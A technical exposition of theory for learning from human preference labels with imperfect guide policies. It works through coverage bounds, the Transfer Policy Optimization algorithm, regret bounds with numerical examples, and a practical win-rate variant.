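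Almost all of this slack comes from assuming the worst possible ratio. The lemma allows the optimal policy to give a response up to 55 times the guide policy's probability, but the largest ratio for this guide is 2.13. Putting 2.13 into $\kappa$ gives a limit of 1.28, close to the true value. Sason and Verdú show that inequalities of this kind have the best possible constants once the limits on the ratios are fixed, so that step can't be improved without tighter limits on the ratios.

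The worst-case ratio grows exponentially with the reward range:

| Reward range $R$ | $\kappa(e^{2R/\beta})$ | Value gap that guarantees a coefficient of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\beta$ | 4.1 | $0.24\beta$ |
| $\beta$ | 9.3 | $0.11\beta$ |
| $2\beta$ | 58 | $0.017\beta$ |
| $5\beta$ | 22,000 | $0.000045\beta$ |
| $10\beta$ | $5 \times 10^8$ | $0.000000002\beta$ |

A range of $10\beta$ is not extreme. If people prefer the best response to the worst 95% of the time, the reward range is about 3, which is $10\beta$ when $\beta = 0.3$. An imperfect reward model is unlikely to have a value gap as small as two billionths of $\beta$. Huang and colleagues write the constant as $O(1)$ on their conference poster, which is correct if $R/\beta$ is fixed but leaves out the number that determines whether the bound is useful.

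The coverage coefficient is an average of ratios, so it can't exceed the largest ratio, $e^{2R/\beta}$, whatever the value gap. When $R/\beta$ is large, $\kappa$ is almost equal to that ratio, so Lemma 3.1 gives a tighter limit only when the value gap is smaller than about $\beta$.

Some guides come close to the huge constant, so it isn't only a weakness of the proof. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.01% and B the rest. A's true reward is 4.6 and B's is 0, but the guide swaps these rewards. The optimal policy produces A about 1% of the time, while the guide policy produces it once in a million samples. The guide policy's value gap is only 0.0099, barely worse than the reference policy's 0.0094. But its coverage coefficient is 99, about fifty times the reference policy's 1.96 and close to the lemma's limit of about 100.

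Best-of-N selection can also violate the ratio limits. When every individual response has low probability, choosing the best of 32 samples multiplies a response's probability by about $32F^{31}$, where $F$ is the share of samples that the guide scores lower. If the guide places an excellent response at the median, the multiplier is about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, so the response almost never appears in the selected data. Including some unselected samples limits this loss of coverage. If half the responses come from the reference policy, the mixture's coverage coefficient is at most twice the reference policy's.

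### Rising reward and collapsing coverage

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a case in which training raises a policy's reward at every step while its coverage gets exponentially worse. They define coverage slightly differently, as the average number of samples needed to find a response with the highest possible reward. Their initial policy needs at most six samples on average. They train it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, using exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't affect the result.

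Before the policy gets within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, it passes through a stage in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The best response becomes so rare that it barely affects the gradient, and progress stalls for an exponentially long time. A KL penalty towards the initial policy doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy get near the highest reward only pulls it back noticeably after coverage has collapsed.

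This doesn't contradict Lemma 3.1. The penalty in their construction can be at most roughly $\varepsilon$, and their proof takes $\varepsilon$ to be at most 1/64. If $\beta$ were 1/64 and the reward range 1, $\kappa$ would be about $4 \times 10^{55}$, large enough to allow almost any collapse. Their setting also differs from guided collection because the training algorithm already knows the rewards instead of having to learn them from labels. But their result is good evidence against reading the lemma to mean that coverage improves whenever reward does.

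Their remedy is to periodically reset the reference policy to the latest policy. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, since the policy has to move only a short distance, and successive stages still bring it to the optimum. Bounds like Lemma 3.1 also have reasonable constants when the penalty is strong. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses a similar step to reverse a KL divergence, and its constant is at most 5 when values are between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is at least 2.

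The lemma implies that, with $R$ and $\beta$ fixed, any guide whose value gap shrinks to zero ends up with nearly perfect coverage. This applies to a very accurate guide and to a learned policy that keeps improving. When the penalty is strong relative to the reward range, the lemma also gives usable numbers for guides with moderate gaps. When the penalty is weak, it can't show that one imperfect guide will collect better data than another, or how many labels either would save. In that case, policy value is a plausible first criterion for choosing a guide, but a developer also needs separate evidence, such as the win rates that Huang and colleagues use in their practical algorithm.

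### A bound based on the guide's errors

Huang and colleagues' appendix contains another bound, Lemma E.5, which uses the errors in the guide's scores instead of its value gap. Its proof begins with an exact formula. Let $\Delta(y) = r^*(x,y) - r(x,y)$ be the amount by which the guide underrates a response. For a single prompt,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi_r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[e^{\Delta/\beta}\right]\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[e^{-\Delta/\beta}\right],$$

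where $\pi_r$ is the guide policy. The guide scoring (1, 1, 0) underrates A by 1 and gets the others right, which gives 1.59 × 0.78, or 1.24, as in the table.

Since a constant $b$ added to every score doesn't affect the guide policy, the lemma can use whichever constant makes the errors look smallest. Replacing the signed errors with their absolute sizes then gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi_r) \;\le\; \min_b\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\exp\frac{|r^*(x,y)-r(x,y)-b|}{\beta}\Big)^{2}\right].$$

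For the same guide, the best choice of $b$ is about 0.17 and the limit is 2.45, less than half the 5.8 from Lemma 3.1. For the guide scoring (1, 2, 0), the limit is 5.0 instead of 16.6. The advantage is much greater when the reward range is wide. If every score is within $\beta$ of the truth after the shift, the coefficient is at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, whether rewards span $2\beta$ or $200\beta$.

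The researchers don't use this bound elsewhere in their theory. Applying it would require knowing the guide's errors on responses from the optimal policy. If the guide has kept those responses out of the data, there may be no labels to estimate those errors from.

The exact formula shows that one large error can do more harm than small errors on every response. If a guide is wrong by $\beta/2$ on every response, too high on half of the optimal policy's responses and too low on the other half, its coverage coefficient is only 1.27. If it is right about everything except one response that the optimal policy gives 1% of the time, and underrates that one by $10\beta$, the coefficient is 219. Overrating that response by the same amount also gives 219, because the guide policy then produces it in more than 99% of samples and barely covers the rest. A test that counts how often a reward model picks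 the better of two responses could easily rank a guide with one large error above the guide with many small ones, even though its coverage is far worse.

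## Choosing among guides of unknown quality

A developer may have several possible guides without knowing in advance which one matches people's preferences on the new task. Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), the theoretical algorithm of Huang and colleagues, estimates the value of each guide policy from the human labels as they arrive, then collects the next response with the candidate with the highest estimate. The candidates also include the distilled policy, which is fitted to all the labels so far.

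### Blocks of rounds

TPO divides a run into blocks of equal length. It uses ordinary online learning for the first fraction $\alpha$ of each block, and a selection subroutine chooses the policy for each remaining round. With blocks of 100 rounds and $\alpha = 0.2$, online learning gets the first 20 rounds and the subroutine chooses the policy for each of the other 80.

Each round produces one label by comparing a response from that round's policy with one from the reference policy. TPO stores the label with a record of which policy produced the first response. The online learner trains only on labels from its own rounds, while the selection subroutine uses all the labels. At the end, TPO returns a distilled policy fitted to the whole dataset.

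The online learner can be any algorithm whose average value gap is guaranteed to shrink towards zero. Huang and colleagues' example is XPO, a variant of DPO with a bonus that encourages the policy to try responses whose rewards are uncertain.

### Optimistic estimates for the guides

The selection subroutine first finds the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the labels so far most probable. Since labels reveal only differences in reward, it measures a policy's value as a gain over the reference policy. The estimate for guide $w$, whose guide policy is $\pi_w$, is

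$$\hat V(\pi_w) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + 16e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|WT/\delta)}{n_w}}.$$

The first three terms give the guide policy's gain if $\hat r$ were the true reward. The last term is a bonus that shrinks as $n_w$, the number of responses collected with this guide policy, increases. $W$ is the number of guides, $T$ the number of rounds, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, $R$ the reward range and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The guide's own scores affect the estimate only through the policy they produce.

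The size of the bonus depends on how well the dataset covers the guide's policy, because coverage affects the error in the guide's estimate. If that policy produced $n_w$ of the $n$ collected responses, the dataset's coverage coefficient for it is at most $n/n_w$. Substituting this into the error bound gives the $\sqrt{1/n_w}$ in the bonus. The count $n_w$ is conservative, because responses from other policies also help when they resemble the guide policy's.

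The bonus keeps TPO from dropping a good guide after a few unlucky labels. Suppose a guide's true gain is 0.3, but its first few comparisons produce a fitted gain of −0.1. An algorithm that chose guides by fitted gain alone would switch to another guide and collect no more responses with this one, so it might never correct the estimate. Overestimates cause less lasting harm, because following an overrated guide produces the labels that bring its estimate down. An unused guide has an infinite bonus, so TPO tries every guide at least once.

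### Building the distilled policy

TPO computes the distilled policy with regularised preference optimisation (RPO), the cautious training method that Liu and colleagues proposed for fixed datasets. It solves a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tfrac{1}{\eta}L(r)\Big\}.$$

$L(r)$ is the misfit between the reward function $r$ and the labels, measured as the average negative log probability that $r$ gives the recorded choices. For each policy, the inner minimisation selects a reward function that makes the policy's gain small without fitting the labels too badly. The outer maximisation then selects the policy with the largest minimum. As labels accumulate, $\eta$ shrinks and misfit counts for more, which limits how unfavourable the selected reward function can be.

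For example, suppose the reference response's score is fixed at 0 and other scores can range from 0 to 3. People have compared response P with the reference 100 times and preferred P 73 times. They have compared response Q with the reference once and preferred Q. The best-fitting scores are about 1 for P and 3, the maximum, for Q, so a policy trained on them would favour Q because of a single label.

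Suppose that lowering a score by one unit offsets two units of total misfit. The unfavourable score for Q is 0, since contradicting one label adds little misfit. The unfavourable score for P is about 0.9, because a much lower score would conflict with too many labels. If we ignore the KL penalty, RPO therefore ranks P above Q.

Subtracting the reference policy's average reward is essential because the minimisation could otherwise lower every score by the same amount, which would not change the predicted choices or help determine which policy is better. The dataset must also cover the reference policy, which TPO ensures by including a reference response in every comparison.

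Liu and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, the max and min can change places. The problem then reduces to the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, which trains the policy to reproduce responses from the baseline, for which they used the preferred responses in the dataset. In their example with responses a, b and c, the imitation loss moves all the probability to a. Changing $\beta$ in DPO wouldn't do this, because it scales the update from each pair without changing its direction.

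The distilled policy is a candidate because, unlike the guides, it can improve with each batch of labels. These include labels on the guides' responses, so a good guide helps train the policy that can replace it. Huang and colleagues call this "self-transfer learning".

### Why the distilled policy gets a pessimistic estimate

A usage bonus wouldn't work for the distilled policy because TPO recomputes that policy after each label. Each new version has collected no responses, so its bonus would be infinite and TPO would always select it, however bad it was. Using the fitted gain without a correction would also be risky, because training favors policies with high estimated value and so tends to exploit errors in the fitted reward.

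TPO therefore uses a lower estimate. It takes the result of the max-min problem, subtracts the misfit of the best-fitting reward function (also divided by $\eta$), and subtracts a margin that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. With high probability, this estimate is at most the distilled policy's true gain. This is because the true reward is one of the functions in the inner minimisation, so the minimum can't exceed the true gain plus the true reward's misfit. The true reward fits the labels almost as well as the best-fitting function, and the margin covers the difference.

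TPO selects the distilled policy only when that policy's lower estimate is at least as high as every guide's upper estimate. If the estimates hold, a distilled policy that TPO selects is therefore at least as good as the best guide. This pessimism prevents TPO from leaving a good guide for a policy that only looks better, but it also delays the switch when the distilled policy really is better.

The lower estimate also limits the harm when every guide is bad. The reference policy has a gain of zero under any reward function. If it is a candidate in the max-min problem, the distilled policy's estimate can't fall below zero by more than the margin. Guides that do worse than the reference policy are therefore no longer selected once their bonuses and the margin are small enough.

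### An illustrative selection

The following example uses invented numbers and a simplified bonus of $1/\sqrt{n_w}$. Guide A's true gain over the reference policy is 0.30 and guide B's is 0.10. Each guide's entry shows its fitted gain plus its bonus.

| Point in the run | Guide A | Guide B | Distilled policy, lower estimate | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: A used 4 times, B 9 times | 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 | 0.20 + 0.33 = 0.53 | −0.15 | Guide A |
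| Middle: A used 100 times, B 16 times | 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.38 | 0.12 + 0.25 = 0.37 | 0.24 | Guide A |
| Late: A used 400 times, B 16 times | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.37 | Distilled policy |

Early on, unlucky labels make A look worse than B. TPO still chooses A because it has used A less and A's bonus is larger. By the middle of the run, the fitted gains are close to their true values, and A has collected most of the data.

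Suppose the distilled policy's true gain is 0.33 in the middle of the run. The policy is already better than A, but its lower estimate is only 0.24, so TPO keeps using A and loses 0.03 of value per round. Late in the run, the policy's true gain is 0.44 and its lower estimate of 0.37 exceeds both guides' upper estimates, so TPO switches to it.

The switch would come far later with the bonus in the formal algorithm. For a reward range of 1, two guides, a million candidate policies, 10,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the bonus is about $611/\sqrt{n_w}$, which is still 6.1 after 10,000 uses of one guide. No policy's true gain can exceed 1, so TPO would never select the distilled policy during the run. It would also divide the guide rounds almost evenly, at about 52% to 48% if one guide's fitted gain were 0.3 higher than the other's. The constants are large because the proof has to cover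 the worst case. Anyone using this rule would need a much smaller bonus, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) questions whether such corrections are needed. It proves that an online learner can follow the policy that looks best under uncorrected estimates and still match the guarantees of earlier optimistic methods. This works because the KL penalty limits probability ratios, so no response disappears entirely from the data. In its experiments, greedy sampling performed about as well as more elaborate methods.

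Guide policies stay within similar limits, so responses from one guide also provide some information about the others. However, the theorem covers learning a policy from labels, not choosing among a few fixed guides. It weakens the case for a large bonus but doesn't show that TPO could work without one.

### Why some online learning remains

All the guides may neglect the same kind of excellent response. RPO will then treat the reward for such responses as poorly supported, and the distilled policy may avoid them too. Selecting that policy would add more of the same data, so the gap could persist for a long time.

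Part of the data comes from the online rounds, whose learner has its own guarantee. After the first block, these rounds make up at least about $\alpha/2$ of the dataset, so the dataset covers the average online policy with a coefficient of at most $2/\alpha$ (10 when $\alpha = 0.2$). RPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, and the average online policy approaches the best attainable value. The distilled policy therefore eventually becomes good even if every guide is useless.

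A larger $\alpha$ strengthens this protection but leaves fewer labelling rounds for the guides, and the online learner may be much worse than a good guide early in the run. Huang and colleagues advise a larger $\alpha$ when a developer has reason to believe that one guide is close to the true reward. This appears to be a slip, because $\alpha$ is the share of rounds that goes to online learning, so more trust in the guides should mean a smaller $\alpha$. They also suggest reducing $\alpha$ towards zero late in a long run.

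The main regret result uses $\alpha = e^{-R/\beta}$. This makes about 14% of rounds online when the reward range $R$ is $2\beta$, but only one in 22,000 when it is $10\beta$. A run with 10,000 labels would then have less than one online round on average. The safeguard would therefore matter only in very long runs, and a developer who wanted protection in a run of this length would have to choose a larger $\alpha$.

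### The cost of comparing with the reference policy

Pairing every response with one from the reference policy simplifies the theory, because every value estimate is then a gain over that policy. But the labels become less informative as the collecting policies improve. Suppose the reference policy usually gives a response with a reward of 0, and two better responses have rewards of 8 and 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reference response beats the first about once in 3,000 comparisons and the second about once in 400. Hundreds of these comparisons could fail to show any difference between the two better responses, but people comparing the two directly would pick the better one 88% of the time.

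*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* uses an example of this kind to prove a lower bound. The reference policy nearly always gives a poor response, and the two good responses are rare and differ in reward by 2. An optimistic learner compares its own response with a reference response in every round. With probability at least 1/64, the learner's value gap stays at 0.01 or more for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with the reward range and can reach about 1,500 when the range is 8. The bound applies to XPO-style learners, so it is directly relevant to TPO's online rounds, although guides might find the good responses sooner.

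In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace factors like the $e^{2R}$ in TPO's estimates to the same weakness: when one response nearly always wins, a tiny error in the estimated win probability can hide a large error in the reward. Their algorithm periodically replaces the comparison policy with a newly trained one, and the number of labels it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range. Replacing the comparison policy in TPO would require reworking the value estimates, because they all use the reference policy as their zero point.

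### Assumptions and computing cost

TPO assumes nothing about how good the guides are, but its guarantees depend on three other assumptions. The first is that the optimal policy is one of the candidates (realisability). If it isn't, the inner minimisation may leave out the true reward, and the distilled policy's "lower" estimate can be too high.

The guarantees also require the true reward and the guides' scores to lie between 0 and a known $R$. Reward models give scores in arbitrary units, so a developer has to rescale them to fit this range. Doubling all of a guide's scores has the same effect on its policy as halving $\beta$, so the scale affects the guide's value gap but not its rankings.

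Finally, the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise the fitted reward depends partly on which pairs the algorithm has collected, so even with many labels, a guide's estimated value could depend on which other guides are in use.

TPO requires too much computation to use with large language models. Before the run, a developer must train a policy for each guide. Each selection requires fitting a reward function to all the labels, solving the max-min problem, and sampling from every candidate to estimate its average reward and KL penalty. TPO repeats this after every label outside the online rounds, so a run with 10,000 labels and $\alpha = 0.2$ involves 8,000 selections.

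Liu and colleagues' simpler loss would reduce the computation needed for each fit, and they used it to train language models. However, their proof that it matches the max-min problem requires the set of reward functions to have a property close to convexity. The finite set in TPO generally lacks this property, so the simpler loss would only be an approximation. It also wouldn't remove the need to estimate every candidate's value, which Huang and colleagues describe as computationally demanding. Their experiments therefore use a version of the algorithm that needs less computation and ranks the candidates by win rate.

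## When the learned policy overtakes the guide

A guide's value gap is fixed, while the learned policy's gap shrinks as labels accumulate. How much a guide can save therefore depends on how long the learned policy takes to catch up. Huang and colleagues prove bounds on the value gap of the distilled policy and on the regret of TPO.

### How fast the distilled policy improves

Theorem 3.2 covers a policy that RPO distils from $T$ labels. The collecting policies can be any that stay within the ratio limits of Lemma 3.1. Leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors, the distilled policy's value gap is at most

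$$e^{2R}\left(1 + \kappa\!\left(e^{2R/\beta}\right)\frac{\bar\Delta}{\beta}\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average value gap of the collecting policies, or the regret divided by $T$.

The proof combines two earlier results. The RPO guarantee bounds the gap by a quantity proportional to the dataset's coverage coefficient divided by $\sqrt T$, and Lemma 3.1 bounds that coefficient using the value gap of the mixture of all the collecting policies. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's penalty is at most the average of the individual policies' penalties, so the mixture's value gap is at most $\bar\Delta$.

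If an online learner collects the data and its average gap tends to zero, the bracketed term tends to 1 and the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

The average online policy has a weaker guarantee of about $\sqrt{C(\Pi)/T}$, where $C(\Pi)$ measures how hard the candidate policies are to explore. For XPO, $C(\Pi)$ is essentially the smallest $M$ for which some single distribution gives every response at least $1/M$ of the probability that any candidate gives it. The distilled policy's bound eventually stops depending on $C(\Pi)$. This would be impossible without a KL penalty, because earlier lower bounds show that the number of labels must then depend on such a measure.

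"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If the online learner's regret is $2\sqrt T$ and $\beta = 1$, the bracket falls below 2 after about 13,000 rounds when the reward range is 2, but takes about $10^{18}$ rounds when the range is 10.

The theorem also covers a developer who never drops the guide. The bracket then stays at a fixed value above 1, but the bound still shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Because a guide policy gives every response some probability, developers can still use its data to train a policy better than the guide. Following the guide for too long slows learning but doesn't limit how good the learned policy can eventually become.

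### A crossing at round 400

Suppose the guide's value gap is 0.05 and the learned policy's gap after $t$ rounds is $1/\sqrt t$. The two gaps are equal at $t = 400$. Over 10,000 rounds, always following the guide gives a regret of 10,000 × 0.05, or 500. Always following the learned policy gives about $2\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 200. Following the guide for the first 400 rounds and the learned policy for the rest gives about 20 + 160, or 180.

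The guide therefore saves 10% if the developer drops it on time and multiplies the regret by 2.5 if the developer never does. Other gaps and learning speeds change the balance:

| Guide's gap | Learned policy's gap | Crossing | Regret, always guided | Regret, never guided | Regret, dropped at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1/\sqrt t$ | 400 | 500 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.01 | $1/\sqrt t$ | 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
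| 0.20 | $1/\sqrt t$ | 25 | 2,000 | 200 | 195 |
| 0.05 | $2/\sqrt t$ | 1,600 | 500 | 400 | 320 |
| 0.05 | $0.5/\sqrt t$ | 100 | 500 | 100 | 95 |

If the guide's gap is $g$ and the learned policy's is $c/\sqrt t$, they cross at $t = c^2/g^2$ and the guide saves $c^2/g$. The saving doesn't grow after the crossing, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the run gets longer. Doubling $c$ quadruples the saving, so guides are most useful for tasks that are slow to learn.

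The guide is less useful when the policy learns faster. Kim and colleagues proved that, with large enough batches, each round of on-policy DPO cuts the error by a constant factor. At that rate, the policy would overtake the guide much earlier.

Regret measures the quality of the responses people judged during the run, but most developers care more about the final model. Putting the first row's average gaps into Theorem 3.2, with $R = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, gives a bracketed term of 3.9 for always following the guide, 2.2 for never using it and 2.0 for dropping it at the crossing. By this measure, dropping the guide at the crossing improves the guarantee for the final policy by about 5% compared with never using it, while always following it nearly doubles the bound.

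### The cost of switching at the wrong time

If the developer drops the guide at round $s$ instead of at the crossing $t^*$, the extra regret in this example is exactly

$$g\left(\sqrt{s} - \sqrt{t^*}\right)^2.$$

| Guide dropped at round | Extra regret |
|---|---|
| 0 (never used) | 20 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 200 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 0 |
| 800 | 3.4 |
| 1,600 | 20 |
| 3,200 | 67 |
| 10,000 (never dropped) | 320 |

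The two gaps are almost equal near the crossing, so using the slightly worse policy there does little harm. A developer who misjudges the crossing by a factor of two in either direction still keeps most of the benefit.

Dropping the guide far too late can do more harm than dropping it far too early. Dropping it early loses at most the saving it would have brought, but the loss from dropping it late has no such limit, because the learned policy keeps improving while the guide doesn't. Keeping the guide until four times the crossing point cancels the whole saving, whatever the values of $g$ and $c$. This asymmetry favours dropping the guide a little early when the crossing point is uncertain.

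### When guided labels teach more, or less

The example assumes that the learned policy improves equally fast on guided and unguided data. If that were always true, guides would not affect learning and would only improve the responses during the run. The coverage argument is a reason to expect a difference.

If each guided label is as informative as two unguided ones, the learned policy catches up with the guide at round 200. The best time to drop the guide is now later than this crossing, at about round 560, because guided labels are still twice as informative when the two policies are equally good. Dropping the guide at round 560 gives a regret of 167, compared with 172 at round 200.

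If the policy learns only half as much from a guided label as from an unguided one, it doesn't catch up with the guide until round 800. Waiting until then to drop the guide gives a regret of 196, barely better than having no guide. Dropping it at about round 250, while the guide is still clearly ahead, gives 189. If the policy learns nothing from guided labels, it never catches up, and a developer who waited for it to do so would follow the guide forever.

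Guided labels probably become less valuable during a run. In the example with three responses, a label from the guide scoring (1, 1, 0) was worth about two from the reference policy. Once the learned policy is close to optimal, its coverage coefficient is close to 1, while the guide's is still 1.24. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so a guided label is then worth only about 0.65 of a label from the learned policy.

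The discussion above applies to sampling from the guide policy itself. With best-of-N selection, the candidates improve along with the learned policy, so the guided responses don't have a fixed gap. The guide stops helping when the samples it scores highest are no more useful for learning than ordinary ones. This may happen much later, or almost immediately if the guide is badly biased.

### The regret bound for TPO

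Theorem 4.3 extends the crossing argument to several guides of unknown quality. Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend only on the reward range $R$, TPO's regret after $t$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\alpha\,C(\Pi)\,t} \;+\; \sum_{\tau}\min(\Delta_{\min},\,\iota_\tau) \;+\; \min\!\left(\sqrt{(1-\alpha)Wt},\;\sum_{w}\frac{1}{\Delta(w)}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of rounds that TPO gives to ordinary online learning, $W$ is the number of guides, $\Delta(w)$ is the value gap of guide $w$, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest of these gaps.

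**Online rounds.** The term $\sqrt{\alpha\,C(\Pi)\,t}$ is the online learner's own regret over its share of the rounds.

**The better of guide and learner.** The sum runs over the rounds in which TPO chooses among the guides and the distilled policy. In each of them, the bound charges either the best guide's gap or $\iota_\tau$, a limit on the distilled policy's gap, whichever is smaller. This limit is

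$$\iota_\tau = \min\!\left(\mathrm{Cov}(\pi_{\text{mix}}),\;\frac{\sqrt{C(\Pi)}}{\alpha}\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixture of all the policies that have collected data so far. The coverage coefficient applies if the dataset covers the optimal policy well. Otherwise the online rounds supply the fallback $\sqrt{C(\Pi)}/\alpha$.

While looking for the best guide, TPO keeps trying an inferior guide $w$ until the bonus in that guide's estimate is too small to make up for its gap $\Delta(w)$. The bonus shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ uses, so this takes about $1/\Delta(w)^2$ uses. Each use adds $\Delta(w)$ to the regret, for a total of about $1/\Delta(w)$. Early in a run, no guide has reached this limit, and the smaller bound on the regret is $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)Wt}$.

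Rejecting a very bad guide therefore adds little regret. Ignoring constants, a guide with a gap of 0.5 adds about 2 to the regret, and one with a gap of 0.05 adds about 20. If one guide is perfect, the sum over rounds is zero, and TPO's regret comes only from its online rounds and from rejecting the other guides.

TPO's cautious estimates guard against switching too early, but the delay they cause can increase regret. In the example with a gap of 0.05, suppose TPO knew the distilled policy's value exactly but overestimated the guide's by $1/\sqrt t$. It would switch when $2/\sqrt t$ fell to 0.05, at round 1,600. That is four times as late as the crossing point, and by then the guide's whole benefit has disappeared. The theorem's bound is too loose to show this loss, because its proof multiplies the sum over rounds by 4, while regret in the example is 180 with perfect timing and 200 with no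 guide.

### Two stages

Huang and colleagues split a run into two stages at $t = W^2/\Delta_{\min}^2$. In the first stage, the bound on regret from the guided rounds is about $W\sqrt t$. It comes from adding the regret from finding the best guide, $\sqrt{Wt}$, to the regret from following it, $\Delta_{\min}t$. The second term is less than $W\sqrt t$ throughout this stage.

After the boundary, the regret from finding the best guide has stopped growing, and the distilled policy determines the bound. The proof then uses a crude regret bound to derive a tighter one. The crude bound limits regret to a constant times $\sqrt t$, so the average regret shrinks towards zero. By Lemma 3.1, the dataset's coverage coefficient then approaches 1. Using this improved coefficient in $\iota_\tau$ gives a regret of about $\sqrt t$, with no dependence on $W$ or $C(\Pi)$.

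With four guides, the boundary depends on the best one's gap as follows:

| Smallest gap | Single-guide crossing in the example | Stage boundary with four guides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

These figures show how the boundary scales, but they leave out factors that depend on the reward range, so they shouldn't be used as a schedule. With those factors included, the two expressions for the overhead of finding the best guide meet $e^{4R}$ times later. When $R = 1$, that is a factor of 55, which would turn 6,400 rounds into about 350,000. The proof's numerical constants and logarithms would make the meeting point later still.

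The boundary also differs from the point at which TPO changes policy. The distilled policy can take over as soon as its lower estimate is high enough, and in the example the switch is justified at round 400. By round 6,400, following a guide with a gap of 0.05 would have led to a total regret of 320, compared with 160 without a guide.

Corollary 4.4 combines the two stages into a result for the whole run, using XPO as the online learner and setting $\alpha = e^{-R/\beta}$. The reference policy gives every response at least $e^{-R/\beta}$ times the probability that any candidate policy gives it. XPO's $C(\Pi)$ is therefore at most about $e^{R/\beta}$, and this choice of $\alpha$ removes it from the online term. TPO's total regret is then about $W\sqrt T$ for runs that end before the boundary, and $\sqrt T$ for runs that end after it if $T$ is "large enough". On their conference poster, Huang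 and colleagues give the regret before the boundary as $\sqrt{WT}$, but the paper's analysis supports this smaller figure only up to $W/\Delta_{\min}^2$ rounds, which is 1,600 rounds with four guides and a gap of 0.05.

The early bound, $W\sqrt T$, is smaller than the bound of about $\sqrt{C(\Pi)\,T}$ for ordinary online learning only if $W^2$ is less than $C(\Pi)$. Huang and colleagues expect the number of guides to be much smaller than the complexity of the policies, but the KL penalty limits that complexity. Under a strong penalty, with $R = 2\beta$, $C(\Pi)$ is at most about 7.4, and the online bound is at most $2.7\sqrt T$, compared with $4\sqrt T$ for four guides. Under a weak penalty, with $R = 10\beta$, $C(\Pi)$ could be as high as 22,000, and the early bound could be far better than the online one. But the constant in Lemma 3.1 is then about $5 \times 10^8$, so the later stage is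 out of reach. The weak penalty that most favors the guides is therefore the setting in which the theory gives the least support to the distilled policy.

Huang and colleagues note that TPO achieves its late-stage regret of about $\sqrt T$ even without guides, using only online learning and the distilled policy. A good guide can help it reach that stage sooner, because lower regret early in the run brings the dataset's coverage coefficient closer to 1.

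### If no guide is good

TPO has to test its guides even when all of them are poor, because their quality isn't known at the start. The formula $\sum_w 1/\Delta(w)$ puts the total loss from testing at about 8 for four guides with gaps of 0.5, and about 80 for four with gaps of 0.05. In the earlier example, a single guide with a gap of 0.05 saved only 20. The loss and saving figures leave out different constants, so comparing them doesn't show whether testing the guides would be worthwhile. But both grow like $1/g$, so a better set of guides increases the loss from testing along with the saving. Guides are more likely to be worth using when the learner is slow or the list of candidates is short.

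The fallback term in $\iota_\tau$ limits the damage from a bad guide. Before the coverage argument takes effect, TPO's regret is at most about $1/\alpha$ times that of ordinary online learning. This factor is 5 when $\alpha = 0.2$. With the $\alpha$ in Corollary 4.4, it is 7.4 when $R = 2\beta$ and 22,000 when $R = 10\beta$. Making $\alpha$ small enough to remove $C(\Pi)$ from one term therefore weakens the protection against bad guides in another.

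The theorem's terms confirm that $\alpha$ should be smaller when the guide is trusted, whereas Huang and colleagues advise a larger one. For a perfect guide among four candidates, with $C(\Pi) = 100$ and 10,000 rounds, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives an online term of 316 and a search term of 190, for a total of 506. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the terms are 707 and 141, for a total of 848. A larger $\alpha$ shrinks the fallback $\sqrt{C(\Pi)}/\alpha$, but that matters only when the guides are bad.

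## Using win rates to decide when to switch

TPO's value estimates take too much computation for a large language model, so Huang and colleagues designed a practical version, Algorithm 3, that uses win rates instead. A guide's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer its response to the learned policy's. Estimating it doesn't require fitting a reward function, measuring a KL penalty, or collecting extra labels, since each training label already shows whether people preferred the guide's response.

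### The selection rule

The learned policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. For each prompt, the algorithm selects either a guide or the learned policy. A person then compares a response from the selected policy with one from the learned policy. After each batch of prompts, DPO or another training method updates the learned policy. A single policy replaces TPO's separate online learner and distilled policy. The algorithm no longer reserves a share of rounds for unguided learning, but at least one response in every pair still comes from the learned policy.

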